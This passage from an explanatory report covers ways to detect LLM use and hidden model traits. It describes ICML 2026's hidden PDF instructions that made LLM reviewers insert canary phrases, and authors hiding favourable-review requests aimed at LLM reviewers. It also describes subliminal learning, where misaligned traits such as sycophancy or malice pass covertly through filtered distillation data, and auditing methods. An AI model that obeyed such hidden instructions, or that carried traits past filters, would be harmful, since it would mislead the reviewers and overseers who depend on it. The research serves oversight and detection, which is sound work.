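The law should make marks more common, but unmarked AI text will not disappear. Dathathri and colleagues point out that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models, which people can run on their own computers. Overseers will still need other methods for text from those models.

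### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

An overseer can also plant a signal in a model's input without the developer's help. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did this in 2026 to enforce a ban on using LLMs in peer review. One of its two policies prohibited LLMs, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The conference assigned the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was acceptable.

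*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers checked compliance. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. In the paper's PDF, they added an instruction, hidden from a person reading it normally, that told an LLM to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the submitted review would probably contain the phrases. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

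The check flagged 795 of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, or about 1.5%. These came from 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. A person examined every flagged review to make sure the reviewer had not simply noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it. The organizers did not use a general text detector. On 53,000 human-written reviews, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have produced 530 false accusations.

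The organizers deleted the flagged reviews. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal" reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted a paper of their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions.

### The guarantee behind the check

Rao and colleagues developed the method and proved a limit on false flags that requires no assumptions about how people write. In their proof, the finished review is fixed and only the organizers' draw is random. If a human review contains 5 of the 1,000 phrases on a list, the chance that the organizers drew one of those five for that paper is 5 in 1,000. Adding up these chances for all reviews gives an upper limit on the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of wrongly flagging at least one review in the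 conference.

Rao and colleagues checked this on 10,022 reviews from a 2021 conference, before ChatGPT existed. One of their lists contained 109,989 invented citations, each made of a surname and a year. The average review contained 0.032 of them, so the limit was 10,022 × 0.032 / 109,989, or about 0.3%. No review contained the citation drawn for it. A list of 1,000 technical terms did much worse. The average review contained 4.6 of them, and about 40 reviews (0.4%) happened to contain the term drawn for them. A random draw therefore gives strong protection only if the list is long and people rarely use the phrases on it.

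ICML used two phrases, which made accidental matches even rarer. A review that happened to contain ten of the 170,000 phrases would have about a 1 in 290 million chance of including both chosen phrases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a family-wise error rate of 1 in 10,000 across all reviews under the ban.

The guarantee no longer holds once a reviewer has seen the instruction, because what they write may then depend on the draw. This is why the manual check was necessary. The guarantee also covers only false flags, not missed violations.

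### What the check missed

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method was easy to evade, especially since it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. A reviewer could delete the instruction or rewrite the answer. They suggest it may have caught only the most careless users, who copied an LLM's output directly into a review.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said in an anonymous survey after the conference that they had used an LLM anyway. The survey excluded people caught by the hidden-phrase check. If 22.5% of reviews also involved an LLM, the check found only about one in 15 of them. This estimate is rough because people chose whether to respond, and some may have used an LLM only to understand a paper, which would leave no hidden phrase in the review.

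Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram. Among reviews of papers under the ban, it classified only 52% as human-written. Some of the other 48% may have complied with the rules, since the ban allowed inadvertent LLM use through tools such as grammar checkers. Pangram's results suggest a widespread problem but are weaker grounds for punishing any one reviewer. The hidden phrases gave much stronger evidence about far fewer people. They also matched the rule closely, because a complete ban applied no matter how much of the review the LLM had written.

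### Objections to setting traps

Some scientists object to the method for reasons other than the risk of flagging innocent reviewers. After ICML rejected the papers, one critic told *Nature* that the action "will only demotivate all the reviewers", according to an extract in Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*.

The dispute continued when NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, hid similar instructions in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who wrote that "a trap that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, argued that the method puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves peer review's larger problems unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and is one of Rao's coauthors,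 said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-generated reviews.

Auer's experience also showed a harm that the family-wise error rate doesn't measure. When he converted a paper to a Word document, the hidden instruction became visible, and he initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors were trying to manipulate an LLM reviewer. His suspicion was reasonable, since some authors had hidden requests for favorable reviews in their papers. He withdrew the objection after finding an instruction in a second paper and reading about others online. The NeurIPS organizers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalize the papers, but this could help only if a reviewer contacted them first.

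## Training experiments: traits carried by data that looks clean

Someone who plants a watermark or a hidden phrase knows what to look for afterward. But LLMs can also leave signals in their output that nobody planted, and other models can pick these up during training. Developers often use distillation, which trains one model (the *student*) to imitate the outputs of another (the *teacher*). They usually filter the outputs first to remove unwanted content, but a filter can only remove what it can detect.

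In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a student model can acquire a trait from a teacher model's outputs even when they have no visible connection to the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*.

### The owl experiment

The main experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers instructed a model to love owls. They put this in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. This model was the teacher.
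2. They asked the teacher to produce lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They discarded every answer that was not a plain list in the required format.
4. They took a copy of the original model, without the owl instruction, and trained it further on the remaining lists. This copy was the student.
5. They asked the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

They repeated this with other animals and with trees. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students, whose number lists came from a teacher with no favorite. Training on numbers alone therefore does not produce the preference.

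Harmful traits also passed through the filter. In one test, the teacher was *misaligned*, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. In another test, they trained students on a misaligned teacher's reasoning about math problems, keeping only correct solutions with nothing objectionable. Those students also became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

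Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data by reading many examples, asking LLMs to classify the data, and putting examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could identify the trait. None of these methods worked reliably. A model can therefore acquire a preference from training data in which it cannot recognize that preference.

The trait also did not pass between unrelated models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from another developer. If the numbers had some general association with owls, Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same partly trained model.

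*Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. This version says that the two base models must be the same "or behaviourally matched". A summary by the DAIR.AI Academy, also titled *Subliminal Learning*, adds that the new version repeated the effect on Google's Gemma models and found transfer between small image classifiers that started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favorite animals are simple traits and that the mechanism is still unclear.

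### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. If a teacher and student start with the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, or at least not away from them.

A made-up model with two weights shows why. Suppose that for a certain input, the output rises by 2 for each unit added to the first weight and by 1 for each unit added to the second. The teacher's weights rose by 0.1 and 0.3 when it acquired its trait, so its output is now higher than the student's by 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3, or 0.5.

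Training closes this gap by changing each of the student's weights in proportion to its effect on the output, perhaps by 0.10 and 0.05. Multiplying the two models' changes weight by weight and adding the results gives 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.025. The sum is positive, which means the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. For small changes, the sum is proportional to the square of the output gap, so it cannot be negative, whatever the input is about. It can be negative if the student started with different weights from the teacher, because the student's weights then affect the output differently.

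The theorem gives only the direction of a single step. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, notes that it shows whether transfer can happen but not how much to expect.

Cloud and colleagues trained a small image classifier, the teacher, to recognize handwritten digits and gave it some extra outputs that had no role in the task. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student then classified handwritten digits with accuracy well above chance, although it had never trained on any.

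### Competing accounts of the mechanism

The theorem does not explain how a list of numbers can carry a preference for owls. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues attribute this to *entangled tokens*. An LLM scores every token in its vocabulary from an internal state that contains far fewer numbers than there are tokens, so it cannot adjust each score independently. Raising the score of "owl" may also raise that of "087". A teacher that favors owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would come to favor owls. As a defense, Zur and colleagues suggest filtering out low-probability tokens when generating the data.

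Schrodi and colleagues instead traced most of the effect to *divergence tokens*, the small share of positions in the data where the teacher's trait changes which token it predicts. They also found that transfer can happen without entanglement. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappears if the student's training skips the divergence tokens.

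Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked whether the signal depends on meaning. A model that favors cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Or the instruction to favor cats might change the numbers through accidental, meaningless connections in the network. To distinguish these explanations, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations but create more accidental connections, which the teacher and student would share.

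Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This supports the second explanation, but Hadley and Gultepe tested only one way of adding noise, on two models and about eight animals. They caution that noise can strengthen the effect without being its cause in an ordinary model.

These accounts may each be right about different traits. Madl trained teachers to favor a single word, such as "seven", and then trained students to copy the teachers' predictions on random text, leaving that word out of the training. The word's probability still rose from less than 1 in 10,000 to about a half. The students had learned to favor "eight", "nine" and other words whose scores are entangled with the score for "seven". When Madl edited the output weights for "seven" to remove this entanglement, the effect vanished. Entanglement also contributed when the data were number sequences,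 but the effect there was small, and Madl does not claim it is the main cause.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) warns that a "link" between an animal and a number can mean several things. The two may occur together in a model's output, or their stored representations may be similar. Someone may be able to identify the animal from the model's internal state, or that state may control the answer. Evidence for one does not establish the others.

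### Searching the data before training

Ideally, an overseer would find the trait before training any model on the data. Hadley and Gultepe looked for it in the internal activity of the original model. Some of their teacher models had an animal instruction in the system prompt. They *steered* others by adding a fixed set of numbers, the animal's steering vector, to the teacher's activations while it wrote.

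Hadley and Gultepe gave the original model 512 number lists from a steered teacher and 512 from a neutral one, then compared the average activations. The difference showed no trace of the animal. They also calculated gradients, which show how the activations would have to change to make the data more likely. In Gemma, the gradients for each animal's data pointed partly toward that animal's steering vector. The signal was weaker in Llama, and for prompted teachers it was absent in both models. They had a list of possible steering vectors to compare the gradients with, and doubt that they would have identified the animal without it.

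Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, got much further with a method called SALVE. It uses a copy of the model to search for the system prompt that best explains the data. They prove that, on average, no other system prompt fits a prompted teacher's data better than the one that produced it. The search has three stages:

1. SALVE keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a *soft prompt*, a set of numbers that takes the place of words in the system prompt. It adjusts these numbers until the model predicts the data as well as possible.
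2. It then asks the model to state its system prompt in words.
3. Because the answers are unreliable, it generates many candidate sentences, keeps those that make the data least surprising to the model, and extends them one sentence at a time.

The researchers ran SALVE 20 times on number lists from teachers that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also has the model put a soft prompt into words succeeded 17 times, while seven methods that work differently never did.

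Some of those seven did find part of the signal. The average surprise of the data was 0.523 nats per token with no system prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's actual prompt. One method found a gibberish prompt that lowered it to 0.452, well over half of the reduction achieved by the actual prompt. Someone using this method would know that some instruction explained the numbers better than none, but not what the instruction was about.

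The same figures show how little data a copy of the model can need to test a proposed instruction, since it can calculate how probable each token is under that instruction. The gap between 0.523 and 0.410 is 0.113 nats per token, so 100 tokens, or a handful of number lists, would provide about 11 nats of evidence. Starting from even odds, that favors the teacher's prompt over no prompt by roughly 80,000 to 1. By contrast, *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually train the student on tens of thousands of examples. The data therefore contain far more evidence than ordinary training needs, but only someone who already suspects the right instruction can calculate these odds directly. SALVE helps by searching for that instruction.

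An overseer without the model is somewhat like a person trying to detect a watermark without its key, although nobody has proved that other tests must fail here. Some hidden traits can also pass to unrelated models. Hu and colleagues showed this for sycophancy (being overly agreeable) and malice. They started with 740,000 pairs of answers, each marked with the one people should prefer, and used an existing method to select 25,000 that best matched an instruction to be sycophantic or malicious. For most of the models tested, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt that revealed the trait. The prompts almost never suggested a trait when SALVE was run on random samples from the same collection.

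SALVE's prompts can also contain made-up details. One recovered from the sycophancy data included a remark about being judgmental about carbs. Apart from the random samples, Hu and colleagues mainly tested data they had built to carry a trait, so the false positive rate on ordinary training data is largely unknown. If a dataset carries several traits, a single prompt may describe only the strongest.

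### Testing the student

An overseer could instead train a student model on the data and see how it behaves. This works only if the overseer asks about the right trait, since a question about favorite animals would not reveal a political bias. The result also depends heavily on how the student is trained and tested.

Nief and colleagues studied students trained with *LoRA*, a common method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The add-on's *rank* determines how complex a change it can make. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at much higher ranks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the weights.

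The result also depended on the system prompt. One set of students named wolves 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training and 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and depends on these settings. It is unclear how far this applies to the GPT-4.1 experiments, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

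A student's failure to show a trait is weak evidence that the data are clean. Hu and colleagues found an animal preference in Llama students trained on data that had hardly affected them before. The preference appeared when they added 16 random tokens to the students' system prompt during both training and testing, and also when they trained only the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students, trained on three times as many examples, named the animal almost every time.

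*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found a similar gap between a student's internal state and its behavior. Students of steered teachers always learned the steering vector, whether or not they showed the preference.

Developers often *quantize* a finished model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, and this can change its behavior after an audit. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) trained student models that named pandas about 55% of the time at 16 bits, compared with 17% for controls. One 4-bit method raised the rate to about 64% and another lowered it to about 29%, although the two methods had almost equally large rounding errors and both preserved more than 99% of the weight change from training. A test at 16 bits could therefore underestimate or overestimate the preference in the model that people use. The study covers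 one model and one preference.

A test may also identify the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 color preferences and found that preferences for similar colors rose together early in training and became more distinct later. A student's new favorite color may therefore be similar to its teacher's but not the same.

### Comparing the student with the original model

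*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that runs the original and trained models on unrelated text and compares their activations, so no one has to ask the model about the trait. According to Hadley and Gultepe, this can expose a trait acquired through subliminal learning. The difference may correspond to certain words, or adding it to the original model's activations may produce the new behavior.

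Hadley and Gultepe's own comparison worked well only when the teacher had been steered. In a student whose teacher had been steered toward cats, the words most closely associated with the average difference were all variants of "cats". When the teacher had been prompted instead, the words included "loneliness" and "infants". The prompted teacher's student had acquired the preference at least as strongly, so the method could miss the trait even when its effect on behavior was obvious.

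Madl's test needs neither the teacher nor any knowledge of the trait. It compares the student with placebo students, trained the same way but by a teacher without a trait, and identifies the token with the most unusual rise in probability. Madl set the threshold using the largest rise in each of 30 placebo students, to allow for chance rises among about 50,000 tokens.

For students with a single-word trait like the preference for "seven", the test had an AUROC of 0.999. Its false positive rate was 6.7%, slightly above the intended 5%. In a related test, the right word was among the top five candidates for all 32 students. Such traits are easy to find in the finished model, even when the word is left out of the training data, because the trait is itself a rise in that word's probability.

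The test was much less useful for sycophancy. Madl measured sycophancy as the increase in students' agreement with false claims minus any increase in their agreement with true ones, so that a general tendency to agree would not count. The students acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy even though their training left out words that directly expressed agreement or correction. The prompts still contained factual claims, so these data were more closely related to the trait than number lists are.

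Swapping parts between models showed that this trait depended on the network's *body*, meaning all its weights except those that convert its internal state into token scores. The test flagged a sycophantic student as abnormal, but no single word represented the behavior, and editing the output weights for the most suspicious words left the sycophancy unchanged. For a behavior that appeared only after a secret trigger, the test likewise detected only a side effect. An overseer using the test would have learned that something had changed but not what to fix.

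Madl also tested a way to predict transfer before training. The method measures how closely the student's first training step points in the direction the teacher's weights moved. In small image classifiers, it predicted with an AUROC of 0.997 which students would acquire the trait. For word preferences in a Qwen model, its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. A developer who relied on the image-classifier result could have approved data that would pass on a trait.

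### Finding an unknown trait from weight changes

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, proposed a way to identify and remove a trait that nobody suspects. In their method, STIFLE, one teacher generates data for several different tasks. The overseer trains a separate copy of the original model on each dataset and records how its weights change. The teacher's trait should change the weights of every copy in much the same way, while the changes from learning each task should differ between copies.

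Averaging the changes would not be enough, because useful skills may change the weights much more than the trait does. STIFLE therefore also takes into account how much each part of the change varies between tasks. In an invented example with three tasks, the sizes of two parts of the weight change are:

| Part of the weight change | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
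| Trait | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| Skill | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.67 | 1.5 |

The skill has four times the trait's mean, but after division by the variance the trait is 100 times larger. The full calculation makes this division for every direction in which the weights changed, without requiring anyone to identify the trait first. Egan and colleagues prove that the result points close to the trait if three assumptions hold. The trait must affect all the copies far more consistently than any skill does. Its strength must not rise and fall with any skill across the tasks, and the tasks must differ enough for their individual effects to cancel out.

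STIFLE was tested on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten tasks, including number lists, lists of names, computer code and news summaries. For each task, STIFLE estimated the trait from the other nine and subtracted it from the student trained on that task. In the tasks where performance was measured, some amount of subtraction removed the preference without harming performance.

A much larger change in the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A person could therefore identify the trait by reading the answers, without having thought to ask about animals. An even larger change made the answers incoherent.

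Egan and colleagues contrast STIFLE with earlier defenses, which required knowing the trait. SALVE could already identify a trait without that knowledge and can work with a single dataset, but it does not remove the trait. STIFLE needs data from the same teacher on many tasks.

The experiments used only one model, one LoRA rank and simple preferences that the teacher's instructions kept constant across tasks. A behavior that appears only after a trigger might not affect every copy consistently, and Egan and colleagues leave this case to future work. STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait, so someone still has to amplify it and judge whether the answers show a new disposition or a change in skill.

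## Bulk measurement: word counts in corpora and audits of models

Many decisions can be based on distributional measurement, without judging any single text, dataset or model output. For example, a publisher drafting rules on LLM use needs to know how many of its papers involve LLMs. A company that rents access to a model needs to know whether the model has changed since the company tested it.

### From a word count to a share of papers

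Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) measured the excess of "these" in biomedical abstracts much as epidemiologists calculate excess deaths in a pandemic. For *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, they counted words in 14.4 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed, extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, and compared it with the actual frequency. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. Nearly all the words that rose above trend in 2024 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives, and a new research topic would not explain their rise. During the Covid pandemic, nearly all the words above trend had been about a subject, such as "respiratory".

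Holzwarth and colleagues convert an excess of this kind into a share of papers. Let β be the share of papers whose authors used an LLM to write or edit them. Let *h* be the share of unaided papers that contain a certain word, and *m* the share of LLM-assisted papers that do. The share of all papers that contain the word, *q*, is a weighted average of the two:

q = (1 − β) × h + β × m

Solving for β gives:

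β = (q − h) / (m − h)

The researchers can count *q*, and they estimate *h* from the trend up to 2022. They cannot observe *m*, because they do not know which papers had LLM help. But *m* cannot be more than 1, which gives a lower bound:

β ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

For "these" in abstracts from December 2025, *q* is 0.50 and *h* is 0.33, so the 17-point gap becomes a lower bound of 0.17 divided by 0.67, or 25%.

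The bound is higher than the gap because some LLM-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. In a batch of 100 abstracts, 25 assisted ones would be enough to explain the count if all of them contained the word. About 8 would have contained it without assistance, and the other 17 make up the gap. If only 70% of assisted abstracts contained it, the true share of assisted abstracts would have to be 0.17 divided by 0.37, or 46%.

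### The 89% estimate

A single word gives a weak bound because many LLM-assisted papers do not contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore used groups drawn from 379 style words and counted a paper if it contained at least one word from the group. A group of the 200 rarest words gave a bound of only 11% for December 2025 abstracts. Adding words that are more common improves the bound by bringing *m* closer to 1, but it also brings *h* closer to 1, and eventually so few unaided papers lack a marker that the result is mostly noise. The researchers tried a range of groups, discarded those with a standard error above 2.5 points, and kept the highest bound, which they treat as an estimate of the true share.

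They applied the method to 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers and estimated that LLMs were used in 19% of full papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 89% in December 2025. For abstracts alone, the December 2025 estimate was 68%. Marker words are more likely to appear in longer sections, so the researchers also compared random 255-word passages. They found LLM use in 68% of passages from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections.

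The 89% covers every paper with some sign of LLM help, whether an LLM drafted the whole text or polished a few paragraphs. It is not an estimate of how much of the literature LLMs wrote.

Holzwarth and colleagues checked the method on simulated collections of 100,000 texts in which they had set the share of LLM-assisted texts. The estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share. This confirms the arithmetic, but the simulation used the same word frequencies for unaided writers before and after LLMs arrived, and the estimator received those frequencies directly. The check therefore could not test whether the trend in real unaided writers' word use continued.

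Surveys offer a rough outside check. The publisher Wiley found that more than 70% of its respondents used LLMs for writing assistance in mid-2025. Holzwarth and colleagues consider this consistent with their result, especially since some people may not admit to using LLMs.

### How much depends on the trend

By December 2025, the trend line extended three years past the last data it was based on. People who read a lot of LLM text may have started to use its favored words themselves, which would raise *h* and make the estimate too high. Others avoid words known as signs of AI. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, studied 2.5 million papers and found that "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. They attribute the fall to both newer models and public awareness. A list of marker words can therefore become outdated, which would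 make the estimate too low.

Small errors matter because common words have little room to become more common. In one analysis, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed list of 251 markers. They found at least one in 95% of papers from 2025 and estimated that 68% were LLM-assisted. These figures imply that about 84% of papers would have contained a marker without LLMs. If the true figure were 90%, because people had adopted some of the vocabulary themselves, the estimate would fall to 50%. If it were 84% but only 98% of LLM-assisted papers contained a marker, the estimate would rise to nearly 80%. The published standard error of three points for the 89% figure covers random scatter around the trend, but not a change in the trend.

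In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) studied 398,296 abstracts with two added safeguards. Lee chose the marker words using half of the journals and measured them in the other half, so that words that stood out by chance would not inflate the result. Lee also ran the method on years before ChatGPT, when the true LLM share was zero. In those years, the gap for a group of words ranged from −0.8 to 2.9 points, which roughly indicates how large an excess can arise without LLMs.

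For 2026 the gap was 33.0 points, far outside that range. The Korean verb for "suggest" alone appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3%. But some of the change in vocabulary may reflect a change in subject. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all classified as style, the gap shrank to 14.7 points. The gap stayed about as large as before in a separate check that matched each abstract with an older one on a similar topic from the same journal.

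Lee also found that the rising words and the plainer words they replaced had become less likely to appear in the same abstract. This suggests that whole abstracts changed style, as they would if an LLM had rewritten them. The pattern is harder to explain if authors were picking up new words one at a time, though an author who had adopted the whole style would also produce it.

### Why the estimates disagree

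Holzwarth and colleagues list three earlier studies that put LLM use in 2024 at between 12% and 16%. These studies reported the frequency gap itself. By the mixture equation, the gap equals β × (m − h), so it is always smaller than the true share, β. If 80% of papers would contain a marker anyway (h = 0.8) and all LLM-assisted papers do (m = 1), the gap is a fifth of the true share.

For Lee's abstracts, the gap of 33.0 points for 2026 becomes 72.1% with Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator. The lower number is a safe minimum, while the higher one is closer to what a publisher wants to know but depends more heavily on the estimate of unaided writing.

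In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) obtained the missing quantity, *m*, by having an LLM write reference texts. They studied peer reviews from four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. They gave an LLM papers to review and measured how often each adjective appeared in its sentences and in those of older human reviews. They then estimated the share of LLM text in the new reviews by finding the mixture of the two that made those reviews most probable. The estimates ranged from 6.5% to 16.9% of the text, depending on the conference. They found no significant sign of LLM use in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

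This approach is weak because its estimate depends on the prompt used to generate the LLM sentences. Suppose an adjective appears in 2% of human sentences, 20% of LLM sentences and 4% of sentences in the new reviews. The estimated LLM share of the new reviews is then (4 − 2) / (20 − 2), or 11%. If a different prompt had led the LLM to use the adjective in only 10% of its sentences, the estimate for the same reviews would be 25%.

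Liang and colleagues found that their method still worked on test collections written with a different prompt. But two studies that used reference texts estimated 18% and 35% for computer science abstracts from early 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models.

The studies also count different things. Liang and colleagues estimated the share of sentences that an LLM had substantially changed, beyond spell-checking. If that share is 10%, the changed sentences could be concentrated in a tenth of the documents or spread across all of them.

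| Study | Texts | Period | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 10% | Frequency gap |
| Liang and colleagues | Conference peer reviews | 2023–2024 | 6.5–16.9% of text | LLM-written reference texts |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% | Gap divided by 1 − h |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 2024 | 52% | Gap divided by 1 − h |
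| Lee | Korean abstracts | 2026 | At least 33% | Frequency gap |
| Lee | Korean abstracts | 2026 | 72% | Gap divided by 1 − h |

### No evidence against a single paper

Like a single "these", the larger groups of marker words provide very little evidence about any one paper. Finding at least one word from the list of 251 has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.84, or about 1.2.

The rate of LLM use in a group does not show how any one author in it worked. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that LLM use in 2025 was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from the United Kingdom. These estimates are also uncertain. The British estimate has a standard error of seven points, and 91% of British papers already contained a marker in 2022, which left little room for an increase. Kobak and colleagues add that native speakers may use LLMs just as often but be better at removing unnatural words.

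### Testing whether a model's behavior has changed

An overseer can apply the same reasoning to a model by collecting many of its answers. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a regulator that has certified a model and later wants to check whether the model's behavior has changed. The regulator can send prompts to the model but cannot inspect its weights.

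The test sends each prompt to both the certified version and the current one. A scoring program rates every answer from 0 to 1 on one behavior, such as toxicity. The test then compares the two sets of scores. The wording of the answers can change completely without triggering an alarm, as long as the scores follow the same distribution.

An auditor would like to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. An ordinary significance test does not allow this, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Richter and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the audit as a series of bets:

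1. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. A small neural network learns from the earlier batches which scores are more typical of the old model. It gives those scores a positive number and scores typical of the new model a negative one, always between −½ and ½.
3. For each new prompt, the auditor takes the number for the old model's score, subtracts the number for the new model's score, and adds 1. The auditor multiplies the wealth by the result.
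4. The auditor raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false positive rate. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 20.

Suppose the network scores mild answers 0.1 and toxic answers −0.1. If the old model's answer is mild and the new one's is toxic, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2. In the opposite case it is multiplied by 0.8, and if both answers are of the same kind it stays the same. When the models behave alike, the factors 1.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, so the average factor is 1 and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the auditor continues.

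Now suppose the new model is more toxic, so that the factor is 1.2 for 30% of prompts and 0.8 for 10%. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by an average of 0.032 per prompt, so the wealth would typically reach the threshold after about 90 prompts.

Almost any update changes a model's behavior slightly, and an auditor may not want an alarm for every small change. Richter and colleagues therefore divide the wealth by e^ε after each prompt, where ε is the tolerance. If the average difference between the network's numbers for the two models is at most ε, the average factor before the division is at most 1 + ε. This is never more than e^ε, so the false positive guarantee still holds. In the example, a tolerance of 0.02 would raise the typical number of prompts from 90 to about 240. With a tolerance of 0.04, which equals the average difference, the wealth would tend to shrink.

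Someone has to decide how much change is acceptable. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues set the limit using the difference between two runs of the same model with different sampling settings. For translation quality, they used the improvement from adding examples to the prompt.

They first tested the method without any tolerance, on three small models whose safety training they had removed. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected nearly 80% of even the altered versions that differed least from the originals. When they compared a model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5%. They also trained a Llama 3 model further on five sets of ordinary tasks. All five versions became more toxic, and the test detected them all at low tolerances. The most toxic version, trained on a mix of tasks that included describing computer code, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse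 less.

The test can find only changes in the behavior that the program scores. Richter and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable scoring program for deception. They also say the test is not designed to find backdoors, because ordinary prompts are unlikely to trigger them.

### Testing whether a service runs the advertised model

Companies often pay a provider to run a published model for them. The provider might store the weights with fewer bits to save money, add a watermark or make a mistake in the software, and the answers would still look plausible to customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for such changes that needs no scoring program and compares the wording of the provider's answers with that of answers from the published weights.

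In the test, an auditor collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both sources, lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt, and counts the positions where they have the same token. If the sources are identical, two answers from different sources should match about as often as two from the same source. In an invented example, answers from the same source match at 6 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at 4. The measure of distance is 6 + 6 − 2 × 4, or 4, before scaling. To find out how often chance produces a distance this large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and recalculate it.

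In trials on models with known changes, such as lower numerical precision or a watermark, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false positive rate of 5%. It was much weaker at detecting a reduction from 32 to 16 bits, which changes the answers very little. It could also detect further training on computer code by comparing how the models continued Wikipedia paragraphs, a task unrelated to that training.

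Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. With the false positive rate set at 1%, fewer than one would be expected to be flagged by chance. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang is a cofounder of Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test, and the paper discloses this.

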